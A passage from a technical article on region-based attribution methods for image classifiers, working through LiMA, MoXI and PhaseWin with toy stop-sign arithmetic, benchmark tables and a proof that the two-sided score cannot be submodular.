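A dividend therefore counts twice in J(S) if its group lies entirely inside S, once if the group is only partly inside, and not at all if it is entirely outside. For the left half of the stop sign, v(A) contains only A's own dividend of 0.05. The leave-out effect contains that 0.05, the 0.70 from A and B together, and the −0.20 from all three regions together, for a total of 0.55.

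So the leave-out effect picks up joint contributions, even before the other members of the group have been selected. But it adds them to everything else the region contributes. A region with a dividend of 0.55 of its own and no interactions would also have a leave-out effect of 0.55. In 2024, Chen and colleagues presented collaboration as a measure of the "collective effect" of regions that do little in isolation. The revised paper describes it as capturing "removal-based necessity", which is more accurate, because a high collaboration score means the model loses something important without the group, whether or not the loss comes from interactions.

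The two measurements can say more about interaction if the analyst subtracts them instead of adding them. The dividends inside S then cancel, leaving only those of groups that are partly inside and partly outside:

leave-out effect − v(S) = v(N) − v(S) − v(N without S)

This holds if the fully hidden image scores 0. Otherwise, its score, v(∅), must be added to the right-hand side to give the interaction. A positive result means that, on balance, the group gains from the regions outside it, while a negative result means that the group and those regions overlap or suppress each other. The table applies both calculations to the earlier examples, where D is one of the two identical signs (author's arithmetic).

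| Group S | v(S) | Leave-out effect | Sum, J(S) | Leave-out effect minus v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (half the sign) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| C (pole) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| A and B (whole sign) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.20 | +0.50 |
| D (one of two signs) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The difference of +0.50 for A suggests that the group is incomplete. Adding B lowers the difference to −0.20 because the strong interaction is now inside the group. Calculating the difference requires no extra model runs, since a search that uses J has already computed both numbers for every group it tried. The difference doesn't show which outside region the group depends on, and a result near zero doesn't prove independence, because positive and negative dividends can cancel.

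The table also shows why the leave-out effect shouldn't be used alone. Among pairs, it is larger for half the sign and the pole (0.85) than for the whole sign (0.60). Removing the whole sign leaves the pole, which still scores 0.30, whereas removing one half and the pole leaves the other half of the sign, which scores 0.05. The group value corrects this ranking. At equal weights, it is 1.40 for the whole sign and 1.20 for half the sign and the pole.

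With equal weights, half the two-sided score, J(S)/2, is the Shapley value of S in a game against the rest of the image, provided the hidden image scores 0. In that game the image is revealed in two steps, S and everything else, in either order. S adds v(S) if it comes first and its leave-out effect if it comes second, and J(S)/2 is the average of the two. For the whole sign this gives 0.70, the same value as in the previous section, where the sign was a single region. For A it gives 0.30, close to the 0.333 from averaging over all six orders (author's arithmetic).

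### How the weights choose the first region

LiMA doesn't use equal weights. Its defaults of 20 and 5 give consistency four times the weight of collaboration, and on the stop sign this changes which region comes first. For a ratio of r to 1, the score of a single region is r · v(i) plus its leave-out effect:

| Weight ratio | A or B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |
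| 4 to 1 | 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75 | 1.20 + 0.10 = 1.30 |

A search that adds one region at a time starts with half the sign when the weights are equal, and with the pole when they are four to one. The two scores are equal when 0.05r + 0.55 = 0.30r + 0.10, where r is the ratio of the weights, which gives r = 1.8 (author's arithmetic). Below that ratio, the credit A gets for its joint contribution with B, before B has been added, outweighs the pole's higher score on its own.

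A very low ratio causes the other problem. Once A is in the group, the search compares adding B with adding C. It chooses B only if 0.80r + 0.60 is greater than 0.35r + 0.85, which means r must be above about 0.56. So only ratios between 0.56 and 1.8 select the two halves of the sign one after the other. At four to one, the whole sign is still the best pair, scoring 3.80 against 2.25 for half the sign and the pole. The search misses this pair because it has already added the pole, a weakness of greedy search that the next section examines.

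The figure of 1.8 applies only to this table. Multiplying every value by the same constant would not change it, because both terms use the same v. But feature similarities and class probabilities differ by more than a constant factor. The similarities can rise steadily where the probability jumps, which changes the gaps between regions more in one term than in the other. A ratio of four to one may therefore work well on real features even though it fails here.

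For a real image, the first round of a search gives the group value and leave-out effect of every region, so an analyst can recompute the ranking at several ratios without running the model again. If the top region changes between one to one and four to one, the explanation depends on a setting that is not part of the model. Later rounds require new runs because a different first choice leads to different groups.

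### Removing the terms one at a time

Chen and colleagues tested the weights by changing one at a time on a random sample of 100 inputs from ImageNet photographs and VGG-Sound, a collection of labelled sound recordings. The column headings give the consistency weight, then the collaboration weight. Each cell gives insertion AUC, then deletion AUC.

| Model | 20 and 5 (default) | 0 and 5 | 20 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
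|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.7981 / 0.1203 | 0.6250 / 0.0975 | 0.7181 / 0.2529 | 0.7879 / 0.0980 |
| ImageBind | 0.7352 / 0.1220 | 0.5689 / 0.1048 | 0.6318 / 0.2438 | 0.7275 / 0.1022 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.7063 / 0.0851 | 0.5123 / 0.0621 | 0.5245 / 0.2225 | 0.6912 / 0.0697 |
| ImageBind, sound | 0.3958 / 0.0583 | 0.3320 / 0.0558 | 0.2227 / 0.1311 | 0.4000 / 0.0545 |

Dropping consistency lowers insertion sharply and slightly improves deletion, because the remaining main term measures only what happens when regions disappear. Dropping collaboration raises deletion to about twice its default value or more, as expected, but it also worsens insertion, which falls from 0.7063 to 0.5245 on the Vision Transformer. The insertion curve records only the response to visible regions, so one might expect consistency alone to score best on it.

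The stop sign example suggests that the collaboration term helps because it gives regions credit for groups that are not yet complete. A search that uses only v(S) selects the pole first and gets an insertion AUC of 0.367, while a search that uses the two-sided score selects the halves of the sign first and gets 0.433. Chen and colleagues also describe the term as most valuable early in the search.

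The collaboration term could be improving the early choices only because its measurements are less noisy, even where no regions interact. Early in the search, the consistency term scores images that are almost entirely black, which are unfamiliar to the network and may produce erratic features, while the collaboration term scores images with only a region or two missing. Removing the collaboration term can't show whether it helps for this reason or because it captures interactions between regions, but comparing the improvement on images with strong and weak measured interactions would help.

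The last column of the table is the closest available test of equal weights. Compared with the default, insertion falls slightly in the three photograph settings, and deletion improves in all four settings. The gap between insertion and deletion is wider at equal weights in every setting, although on the Vision Transformer the difference is only 0.0003 (author's arithmetic). With so few inputs, this is weak evidence for equal weights, but it gives no reason to prefer a four-to-one ratio unless insertion matters most. Increasing the consistency weight to 40 improves insertion and worsens deletion in all four settings. Chen and colleagues call their default a fixed operating point and don't claim it is best everywhere. Among the nonzero weights they tried, the largest relative fall in insertion was about 3%.

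The two minor terms make little difference on photographs. In a separate test on ImageBind, consistency and collaboration alone reached 0.7403 on insertion and 0.1290 on deletion, against 0.7463 and 0.1280 with all four terms. On sound, removing confidence raised insertion from 0.3958 to 0.4279. An analyst who wants an easily interpreted score could leave out both terms with almost no loss.

The minor terms mattered much more in the 2024 version, where Chen and colleagues gave all four a weight of 1. They tested the terms on Celeb-A, a set of celebrity faces, and on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs:

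| Terms used | Faces, insertion | Faces, deletion | Birds, insertion | Birds, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5752 | 0.1054 | 0.7262 | 0.0613 |
| No effectiveness | 0.2616 | 0.1993 | 0.7227 | 0.0623 |
| No collaboration | 0.5750 | 0.1088 | 0.7090 | 0.0811 |
| No consistency | 0.5712 | 0.1067 | 0.6753 | 0.0651 |
| Effectiveness only | 0.5615 | 0.1211 | 0.6383 | 0.0835 |

On faces, the effectiveness term alone does nearly as well as the full score, which is surprising because that term contains no target. The regions may partly explain this. In that version, Chen and colleagues built each region from patches that another attribution method, HSIC-Attribution, had ranked as similarly important, and HSIC-Attribution alone scored 0.5692 on insertion. The division into regions therefore contained much of the information about importance before the search began. Removing collaboration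 barely changed the face results, but on birds it raised deletion from 0.0613 to 0.0811.

In the same paper, giving confidence a weight of 20 lowered the insertion score on birds from 0.7262 to 0.5979. The same weight gave 0.7276 when applied to consistency and 0.7174 when applied to collaboration. Confidence is risky to weight heavily because it can favour certainty about the wrong class, which fits the very small weight it has in the current version.

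When the analyst asks which regions of a misclassified photograph would support the correct class, neither main term does well alone. On ImageBind, Chen and colleagues report an insertion AUC of 0.2949 without the collaboration term, 0.2691 without the consistency term, and 0.4681 with both. With up to a quarter of the image revealed, the highest confidence in the correct class was 0.0821 without consistency and 0.5351 with both terms. The low confidence without consistency would make sense if the full image already scores low for the correct class, because removing regions could then lower that score only a little.

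### Similarity or probability

The two-sided score works with any v. LiMA's main terms use feature similarity, while Gu and colleagues use class probability for image classification. Two regions can appear to interact under one choice of v but not under another.

CLIP-style classifiers turn similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant and applying softmax, which makes each label's probability depend on its lead over the others. Take a fictional model with a constant of 100 and only two labels, "stop sign" and "balloon". The similarity to "balloon" stays at 0.25 throughout, and each half of the sign raises the similarity to "stop sign" by 0.03:

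| Visible regions | none | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "stop sign" | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Probability of "stop sign" | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The halves contribute independently when measured by similarity, so their interaction is 0, but it is 0.50 when measured by probability (author's arithmetic). Both values are correct for the score used. The halves' contributions add up in the features, but the decision changes only when their total exceeds the rival label's score, so neither half can change it alone.

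Once the model is nearly certain, adding or removing evidence barely changes the probability. If further regions raise the similarity to 0.31 and then to 0.36, the probability goes from 0.9975 to 0.99998. Removing the last regions lowers it by only 0.0025, so their leave-out effect is almost zero even though the similarity falls by 0.05. So many regions can look unnecessary in a photograph that the model recognises easily. Together they contain more evidence than the model needs, but a score based on probability can't rank them.

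A group's similarity to one class doesn't account for its similarity to competing classes. Suppose the group's similarity to "stop sign" stays at 0.26, but adding another region raises its similarity to "balloon" from 0.25 to 0.29. The probability of "stop sign" drops from 0.73 to 0.05 and the model changes its answer, but the consistency score stays the same. LiMA's confidence term doesn't correct this, because the model is now confident about "balloon". This omission is serious for misclassified images, where another class has scored higher than the correct one.

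For ordinary classifiers, cosine similarity can also differ from the decision because it ignores the length of the feature vector. The class score before softmax usually depends on that length. A nearly black image could produce features that point in the right direction but are too short to give the class a high score. CLIP avoids this problem by normalising its features before comparing them with text.

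The published results don't settle whether probability or similarity gives better explanations. On CLIP ViT-L, an exhaustive greedy search using probability scored 0.8239 on insertion and 0.1388 on deletion in experiments by Gu and colleagues. LiMA, using mainly similarity, scored 0.7441 and 0.0926. But RISE, which is the same method in both papers, also scored much higher on insertion in the tests by Gu and colleagues (0.6364 against 0.5345) and worse on deletion (0.3161 against 0.1615), so the test conditions clearly differ and could account for the whole gap. Probability also has a built-in advantage, because the insertion and deletion curves plot class probability too.

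Log-odds are a reasonable compromise for explaining the model's decision. In the two-label example, they equal 100 times the difference between the two similarities, so they respond to the rival label and don't flatten out near certainty. They also give the halves of the sign an interaction of 0. An analyst who reports synergy from probabilities should recompute it in log-odds, using the same model runs. If the synergy disappears, it came from the threshold between the classes, and the model didn't need to combine the two regions in any other way.

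## Building an ordered group one region at a time

An image with 49 regions has about 8.2 billion different groups of ten, which is too many to compare. Greedy search builds a single group one region at a time. It scores each of the 49 regions alone and keeps the best one, then scores each of the other 48 as a second member and keeps the best of those. It continues this way and never drops a region it has chosen. Reaching ten regions takes 49 + 48 + … + 40 = 445 scores (author's arithmetic).

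The result is an ordering of the regions. Its first k regions are the explanation of size k, so each explanation contains all the shorter ones. But the best group of a given size doesn't always contain the best smaller groups. In the stop-sign image, the pole has the highest value of any single region, while the best pair is the two halves of the sign, so no ordering can give the best explanation at both sizes. A greedy search on v takes the pole first and gets a pair worth 0.35, although a pair worth 0.80 exists.

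### What a greedy step adds up

MoXI, from Sumiyasu and colleagues, runs this search on v itself. Finding the group of size k with the highest v is NP-hard in general, so they use a greedy search instead of an exact one. Their contribution is to show how each greedy step relates to Shapley values and interactions.

Let S be the group so far and b a candidate. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

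v(S ∪ {b}) = v(S) + [v({b}) − v(∅)] + [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v({b}) + v(∅)]

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. The first bracket is what b contributes alone. Sumiyasu and colleagues call it the self-context Shapley value, because it is b's Shapley value in a game where b is the only player. The second bracket is the interaction between b and S when S counts as one large region and nothing else is visible. The candidate with the highest v(S ∪ {b}) is therefore the one with the highest sum of self-context Shapley value and interaction with S.

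Suppose the left half of the stop sign, A, is already visible. The other half, B, scores 0.05 alone plus 0.70 for its interaction with A, a total of 0.75. The pole scores 0.30 alone and has no interaction with A, so B is added next, although the pole scores six times higher alone. With the two identical signs, once D is visible, E scores 0.80 alone minus 0.80 for its interaction with D, a total of 0, so any region that adds new evidence is added before E (author's arithmetic).

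The equation holds for any v, so it is not evidence that a particular model combines regions. The split between the two brackets also depends on the scale. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so a greedy search on v picks the same regions on either scale, but the amount that counts as interaction can change, as it did for the two labels in the previous section. Sumiyasu and colleagues concede that the algorithm "seems trivial in hindsight", but point out that earlier work ranked pixels by Shapley value alone and so left out the second bracket.

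The number of groups needed to compute an exact Shapley value doubles with each extra region, but MoXI measures each candidate only against the group it has built so far, so its number of model runs grows with the square of the number of regions. In exchange, it measures each interaction in only one context, with everything outside the group hidden. Interactions also can't affect the first choice, because there is no group yet for a region to interact with, which is why MoXI would start with the pole.

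### Removing regions instead of adding them

The deletion version starts from the full image and removes whichever region lowers the response most. Write L(S) for the leave-out effect of S, and R for the regions that are neither in S nor equal to b. Then

L(S ∪ {b}) = L(S) + L({b}) − Δ(S, b | R)

where Δ is the interaction defined earlier, again with S as one large region. Sumiyasu and colleagues write this differently. They measure the separate effects of S and b with the other already hidden, which gives the interaction a plus sign, but both forms select the same region.

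The minus sign means that a deletion search favours regions that are redundant with those already removed. For the two identical signs, L({D}) and L({E}) are both 0 and their interaction is −0.80, so removing E after D has an effect of 0.80. But because removing either sign alone has no effect, the search can first remove many background patches that each have a small positive leave-out effect.

On the stop-sign image, deletion first removes half the sign (A), which leaves a score of 0.35, and then the pole (C), which leaves 0.05. Removing the other half of the sign (B) second would have left 0.30. MoXI therefore orders the regions C, A, B when it adds them and A, C, B when it removes them, so neither order puts both halves of the sign first. The two-sided score with equal weights does put them first, giving the order A, B, C (author's arithmetic, with ties going to A).

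### A thousand photographs

To test MoXI, Sumiyasu and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each class, that a small Vision Transformer classified correctly. They revealed the 196 patches of each photograph in the order each method gave and recorded how often the model named the right class.

With only the first 4% of patches in MoXI's order visible, about eight per image, the model was right 90% of the time. The figure was 25% with Shapley values, 4% with attention rollout and 2% with Grad-CAM. In the deletion test, hiding the 10% of patches selected by MoXI cut accuracy to 16%, while hiding the same share selected by Grad-CAM or attention rollout left it at about 79%. Results were similar on a second Vision Transformer and on ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

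These gaps are very large, but part of them comes from the design of the test. MoXI searches for the patches that most raise the model's confidence in the correct class, and the test then measures whether the model predicts the correct class from those patches. Grad-CAM and attention rollout don't use the model's response to masked images. MoXI also uses a separate patch order for each test, while the other methods must use one order for both. The Shapley values are estimated from 200 random samples, so sampling error may explain some of the gap between 25% and 90%.

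A fairer comparison is with a reduced version of MoXI that ranks patches by the first bracket alone. It hides patches in the same way, uses the same model scores and starts with the same patch, so any difference must come from the interaction term. Accuracy again rises faster with the full version. Sumiyasu and colleagues attribute this to overlapping information, as they did with the duck, so the result provides little evidence about synergy.

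MoXI is also fast, because it can stop early. Ranking all 196 patches would take 19,306 model runs, but MoXI stops adding patches once the model gives the correct answer, which took a median of six steps, or 1,161 runs (author's arithmetic for both counts). The software runs all the candidates for each step in one batch. Insertion took an average of 0.60 seconds per image and deletion took 1.34 seconds, compared with 17.9 seconds for the estimated Shapley values. However, the Shapley calculation scores every patch, while MoXI leaves most unranked.

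Early stopping can give an unstable result. With a thousand classes, the correct one can rank first with very low confidence, and the next few patches may change the model's answer again. Sumiyasu and colleagues noticed this instability and added an optional setting that continues the search until confidence passes a chosen threshold. An analyst who wants to present the group as sufficient for recognition should use this setting.

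### Searching from both ends

LiMA runs greedy search on its own four-term score. Fully ranking 49 regions this way would take 1,225 score evaluations, each requiring two model runs. To reduce this number, Chen and colleagues build the ranking from both ends at once.

In each round, LiMA scores every unplaced region as the next addition to the front list and adds the best one. It then takes the eight lowest-scoring regions as candidates for the back list. It scores each candidate together with the regions already in the back list, and puts the one that gives the lowest score at the start of that list. When no regions remain, the ranking is the front list followed by the back list.

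Each round places two regions, so filling the front takes 49 + 47 + … + 1 = 625 scores. Filling the back takes eight scores per round until fewer than eight candidates remain, which adds 180. The total of 805 matches Chen and colleagues' count and is 34% below 1,225. They give upper limits of 1,660 model runs for LiMA and 2,500 for plain greedy search.

When the two sides of the score have equal weight, J(S) and J(N without S) add up to 2v(N), so the lower a group's J, the higher the J of the remaining regions. Choosing the region that keeps the back list's score lowest therefore also keeps the score of the remaining regions as high as possible. This is only approximately true at LiMA's actual weights of four to one.

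The saving costs some accuracy. On ImageBind, Chen and colleagues compared plain greedy search with several sizes of candidate pool for the back list:

| Candidates for the back | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy search | 0.8099 | 0.1260 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.6445 | 0.2048 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.7303 | 0.1309 | 18 |
| 8 (default) | 0.7463 | 0.1280 | 20 |
| 16 | 0.7542 | 0.1269 | 25 |

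With the default, insertion falls by 7.9%, while deletion hardly changes. Doubling the pool to 16 recovers only about an eighth of the lost insertion, so a small pool is probably not the main cause. A more likely cause is that LiMA fixes the back of the ranking early, when the front group is still small and it isn't yet clear which regions will become useful beside it. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect. An unlimited pool would need 1,225 scores again and save nothing (author's arithmetic). For an analyst with a few photographs to explain, the plain search is worth the extra 12 seconds per image.

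### LiMA against RISE, Kernel SHAP and Grad-ECLIP

The main comparison uses 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a specially weighted linear regression to sampled groups. Grad-ECLIP combines gradients with attention inside the network and works only on CLIP models with a transformer. Each table cell gives the insertion AUC and then the deletion AUC, both from Chen and colleagues. The LiMA results use SLICO regions.

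| Method | Model runs | CLIP ViT-L | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 1,660 | 0.7441 / 0.0926 | 0.7463 / 0.1280 | 0.6058 / 0.0642 |
| RISE | 500 | 0.5345 / 0.1615 | 0.4699 / 0.1528 | 0.4750 / 0.1145 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 | 0.3588 / 0.2808 | 0.4714 / 0.3736 | 0.3109 / 0.2104 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 0.4783 / 0.1374 | – | – |

On CLIP, LiMA's insertion score is 39.2% higher than RISE's, 107.4% higher than Kernel SHAP's and 55.6% higher than Grad-ECLIP's. Its deletion score is 42.7%, 67.0% and 32.6% lower, respectively (author's arithmetic from the table). The paper's text gives the insertion gain over Grad-ECLIP as 61.8%, which would require a LiMA score of about 0.774. The table's score of 0.7441 is more likely to be right, because it is consistent with the 10.2% gain over the 2024 version that the text also reports.

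LiMA uses more than three times as many model runs as RISE, but the extra runs alone are unlikely to explain its advantage. Gu and colleagues gave RISE 5,000 runs in a comparison on CLIP, and it still scored well below plain greedy search, which used about 1,736. They also converted every method's heat map into a ranking of the same kind of regions before testing it. Under those conditions, greedy search beat Grad-ECLIP by 27.0%, about half of LiMA's margin in its own paper (author's arithmetic). Too many conditions differ to say why the margin was smaller, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on the test. Gu and colleagues' comparison is not an independent replication, because Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao co-wrote both papers.

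The advantage also varies with the kind of image. On Celeb-A faces, Chen and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.5849 for LiMA and 0.5703 for RISE, a gain of 2.6%. On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, LiMA's insertion score is 7.3% higher (author's arithmetic) than Grad-CAM's, which is the best among methods from other teams. Chen and colleagues suggest that aligned faces and pictures of a single bird involve fewer complex interactions, so a search that accounts for interactions helps less. That would fit the theory behind the method, but they didn't measure interactions in these datasets, and the models and the difficulty of the images also differ.

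LiMA takes 8.8 seconds per image on CLIP, compared with 2.0 for RISE and 0.05 for Grad-ECLIP. On LanguageBind it takes more than three minutes. Chen and colleagues recommend it for offline audits and research, where accuracy matters more than speed, but not for interfaces that charge for each model run.

### The guarantee that didn't hold

A score is submodular if the gain from adding a given region never increases as the group grows. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a guarantee for greedy search when the score is submodular, never falls when a region is added, and is zero for the empty group. Under these conditions, the greedy group of size k achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score for that size.

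Chen and colleagues relied on this result in the 2024 version of their method, which used plain forward search. They presented a proof that the four-term score is submodular and never falls, provided the added region is "contributing to model interpretation". If that were right, greedy search could never do very badly. On correctly classified images from three datasets, the reported gains over HSIC-Attribution were modest, averaging 2.5% on insertion and 4.9% on deletion.

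In the stop sign example, every region raises v in every context, so every region contributes by any ordinary reading of the condition. But v still isn't submodular, because A adds 0.05 to an empty image and 0.75 when B is visible. The guarantee fails too, since the greedy pair's score of 0.35 is only 44% of the best pair's 0.80 (author's arithmetic).

One might hope that the two-sided score behaves better than v, because it credits A for its joint contribution before B arrives. Gu and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can't be submodular unless it is purely additive, with each region adding the same amount whatever else is in the group. The proof is short. Take two regions i and j and a group S that contains neither, and let R be all the other regions. The second difference of J measures how much i's gain changes when j joins first:

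Δ_J(i, j | S) = J(S ∪ {i, j}) − J(S ∪ {i}) − J(S ∪ {j}) + J(S)

Substituting J(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S) gives

Δ_J(i, j | S) = Δ_v(i, j | S) − Δ_v(i, j | R)

where Δ_v is the ordinary interaction in v. Exchanging S and R reverses the sign of the right-hand side, so

Δ_J(i, j | R) = −Δ_J(i, j | S)

If J is submodular, all its second differences are zero or negative. They also come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so they must all be zero. Each region's gain then doesn't depend on the other regions, so J is additive.

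For the two halves of the stop sign, the second difference of J is 1.40 − 0.60 − 0.60 = +0.20 with nothing else selected. With the pole selected, it is 1.80 − 1.20 − 1.20 + 0.40 = −0.20 (author's arithmetic). Whenever J has diminishing returns for a pair in one context, it has increasing returns for that pair in the opposite context.

The proof assumes equal weights, but LiMA now weights the two sides four to one. If x and y are the interactions of i and j in v given S and given R, the two second differences at weights of r to 1 are rx − y and ry − x. When r is greater than 1, both can be zero or negative only if x and y are also zero or negative. LiMA's two main terms can therefore be submodular together, but only for a model with no synergy between any two regions in any context (author's derivation). With such a model, there would be little reason to look for regions that matter only in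 combination.

The current version of LiMA drops the claim. Chen and colleagues now write that complementary evidence can produce synergy and that distracting regions can lower the score, so they don't assume that returns diminish or that the score always rises. They describe the search as a practical ranking strategy and justify it with experiments.

A completed greedy search can show that a score is not submodular on a particular image, because the gains of a submodular score never rise from one step to the next. With equal weights, the gains on the stop sign are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40, and the rise at the second step rules out submodularity. Gu and colleagues plotted the response curves of two models that locate objects from text, Grounding DINO and Florence-2, on the same image. Grounding DINO's gains mostly shrank, while Florence-2's grew through most of the search. This is only one image,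 but it suggests that the balance of redundancy and synergy depends on the model as well as the image.

Chen and colleagues looked for something similar on a larger scale. They ranked the regions of 1,000 correctly classified photographs on three models and counted the jumps, or steps at which the response changed by more than 0.5. Models with more capacity or larger-scale pre-training had more jumps. Chen and colleagues warn that this count isn't a formal test of synergy, because one region with a strong effect of its own also produces a jump. The group values from the search can often separate the two cases. For example, B produces a jump of 0.75 when it joins A but scores 0.05 when shown alone.

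Greedy search does well on benchmarks even though the guarantee doesn't apply. Gu and colleagues point out that insertion AUC rewards an early rise in the response, and that greedy search takes the largest immediate gain at every step. This explains the benchmark results, but it doesn't ensure that the selected group is close to the best one of its size. They prove new guarantees under other assumptions, mainly that most of the gain comes from the first region selected in each meaningful part of the image. These guarantees also require J to track v closely, and the researchers give an artificial example where J is 0 for every group although v varies widely. A stop sign split across regions doesn't fit the main assumption well, because most of the gain comes from the second piece selected.

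### From an order to a heat map

An order shows which region came first but not by how much, so Chen and colleagues turn it into scores for display. The first region gets a fixed starting value. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of the latest change in the score:

heat(i) = heat(i − 1) − |J(S_i) − J(S_{i−1})|

Here S_i is the group of the first i regions. Consistency and collaboration have equal weight, regardless of their weights in the search. The reasoning is that if adding a region changes little, that region must be about as important as the one before it.

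This gets the comparison wrong. The change in J measures what the new region adds to the group, and the formula treats it as the distance between the new region and its predecessor. For the stop sign, with equal weights in the search and a starting value of 1 (author's arithmetic):

| Region, in order | J after adding it | Change in J | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (half the sign) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
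| B (other half) | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C (pole) | 1.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

A and B are interchangeable in this example, and A came first only because of a tie-break. Yet B scores 0.80 below A, its other half, and appears closer to the pole than to A on the map. B also becomes colder as its contribution grows. If the search uses LiMA's own weights, the order is C, A, B, and the two halves are still 0.60 apart.

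Synergy makes the error easy to see but doesn't cause it. If three independent regions each add 0.30 to v, each changes J by 0.60, so their heats are 1.00, 0.40 and −0.20, although all three matter equally. If the stop-sign image also included a patch of sky that never affects the model, the patch would come last and change nothing, so it would get −0.20, the same as the pole (author's arithmetic).

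The evidence for the formula is a comparison with a map whose values fall by 1 at each step. The formula raised μFidelity, the correlation between the importance given to regions and the loss of response when they are hidden, from 0.3208 to 0.3334 on CLIP, from 0.3378 to 0.3551 on ImageBind and from 0.3889 to 0.4096 on LanguageBind. These are small gains over a very weak alternative. LiMA also loses most of its lead on this measure, scoring 0.3334 on CLIP against 0.3244 for RISE. On an ordinary ResNet-101 it scores 0.4203, well below HSIC-Attribution's 0.5805. A correlation with individual scores is a poor test when regions interact. Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that a network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs. The same problem is a reason for caution in interpreting the map's colours, which represent those individual scores.

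The flaw misleads people looking at the map, who will naturally read a large difference in colour as a large difference in importance. It doesn't affect LiMA's insertion and deletion results, because those curves use only the order of the regions.

Colouring each region by its own change in J would be more sensible, but B would then look more important than A (0.80 against 0.60) only because it was added second. Averaging the changes over all orders removes that effect. For the two-sided score, however, the averages are exactly twice the Shapley values, so the map would no longer show that A and B work as a pair (author's derivation).

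A plain list is safer than any of these maps. It can give the regions in order, the value of v after each addition, and a note wherever two consecutive regions were nearly tied. Finding ties in the front list requires no extra scoring, because the search already scored each region as a candidate for the place before its own. For the stop sign, A and B both scored 0.60 in the first round, so either half could have come first. The rise in v from 0.05 to 0.80 shows how much the model gains from having both.

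## Finding a compact group with fewer model runs

Greedy search needs at least one region that appears useful before the regions it works with are added. Suppose a hypothetical image contains two stop signs, each divided into two regions. A and B are the halves of one sign, and C and D are the halves of the other. Half a sign contributes nothing to the model's decision, so v(S) is 1 if S contains both A and B, or both C and D, and 0 otherwise.

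Showing a single region scores 0, because its other half is missing. Leaving out a single region costs nothing, because the other sign is still whole. Every region therefore has a two-sided score of 0, and greedy search has to make its first choice at random. Suppose it picks A:

| Group S | v(S) | Leave-out effect | J(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
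| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pair A and B scores the same as the pair A and C, even though B completes the sign and C doesn't. A and B score 1 because they are enough for recognition, while A and C score 1 because hiding them breaks both signs. Every pair scores 1 and every group of three scores 2, so J depends only on how many regions are in the group (author's derivation). Even a search of every possible group couldn't use J to find out which halves belong together.

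Searching the six pairs by v finds AB and CD, which score 1 while the other four score 0. A greedy search on v would also succeed in this small image, since whichever region it takes first has a partner. But if the four halves were among 49 regions and the other 45 had no effect, the search would pick regions at random until it hit a half, which would take ten steps on average.

Testing all 1,176 pairs of 49 regions takes slightly fewer runs than a greedy search on v. But there are 18,424 groups of three and about 450 million groups of eight (author's arithmetic), so testing every group quickly becomes impractical as group size grows. Some recent methods do the one-at-a-time search with fewer model runs, and others test whole groups from the start.

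### PhaseWin

PhaseWin, from Gu and colleagues, works in phases so that it doesn't have to rescore every remaining region after each choice. Each phase starts with a full scan that measures the gain of every remaining region, given the group so far. The region with the highest gain joins the group as the anchor, and its gain g becomes the reference for the others. PhaseWin then sorts the others using two fractions, ρ_del and ρ_sel, where ρ_del is the smaller:

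- A region with a gain of at least ρ_sel · g enters the pool for this phase.
- A region with a gain of ρ_del · g or less drops out of the search.
- Any region in between waits for the next scan.

PhaseWin places the best regions in the pool in a window, which holds up to 16 regions when the image has 50. It recomputes the gains of only one or a few of them at a time. It usually adds a region whose gain has not dropped much, although it can postpone the choice. The added region's gain becomes the reference, and the next region in the pool takes the free place in the window. If a recomputed gain falls below a set fraction of the reference, PhaseWin ends the phase early and begins a new scan.

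The thresholds can discard regions that depend on each other. In the earlier image with one stop sign and a pole, a search on v makes the pole the anchor, with a gain of 0.30. Each half of the sign has a gain of 0.05, a sixth of the pole's. With ρ_del at 0.1 the halves stay in the search, but at 0.2 PhaseWin would discard them both (author's arithmetic). A region that matters mainly in combination with another has a small gain until the other is added, so the threshold can't distinguish it from an unimportant region. Gu and colleagues set ρ_del very low, so that PhaseWin rarely discards anything.

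PhaseWin also adds regions one at a time, so it can't solve the problem of the two divided signs. In the first scan every gain is 0, so every region passes the threshold and the choice is as random as before.

### What PhaseWin guarantees

The theory assumes that the image has q meaningful parts, each covered by one or more regions. J must depend mainly on which parts the group has touched. The gain from touching a new part must never grow as the group grows, and each further region from a part already touched may add at most a small amount ε. Every untouched part must keep at least one region in the search. Under these conditions, Gu and colleagues prove that the first k regions satisfy

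J(first k regions) ≥ c · [J(best group of up to k regions) − kε]

The factor c approaches the classical 1 − 1/e when the choices in the window are nearly as good as those of a full scan and PhaseWin discards almost nothing. If v and J also stay within linear bounds of each other, a weaker bound holds for v. PhaseWin needs at most q + 1 scans, so the number of model runs grows in proportion to n instead of n².

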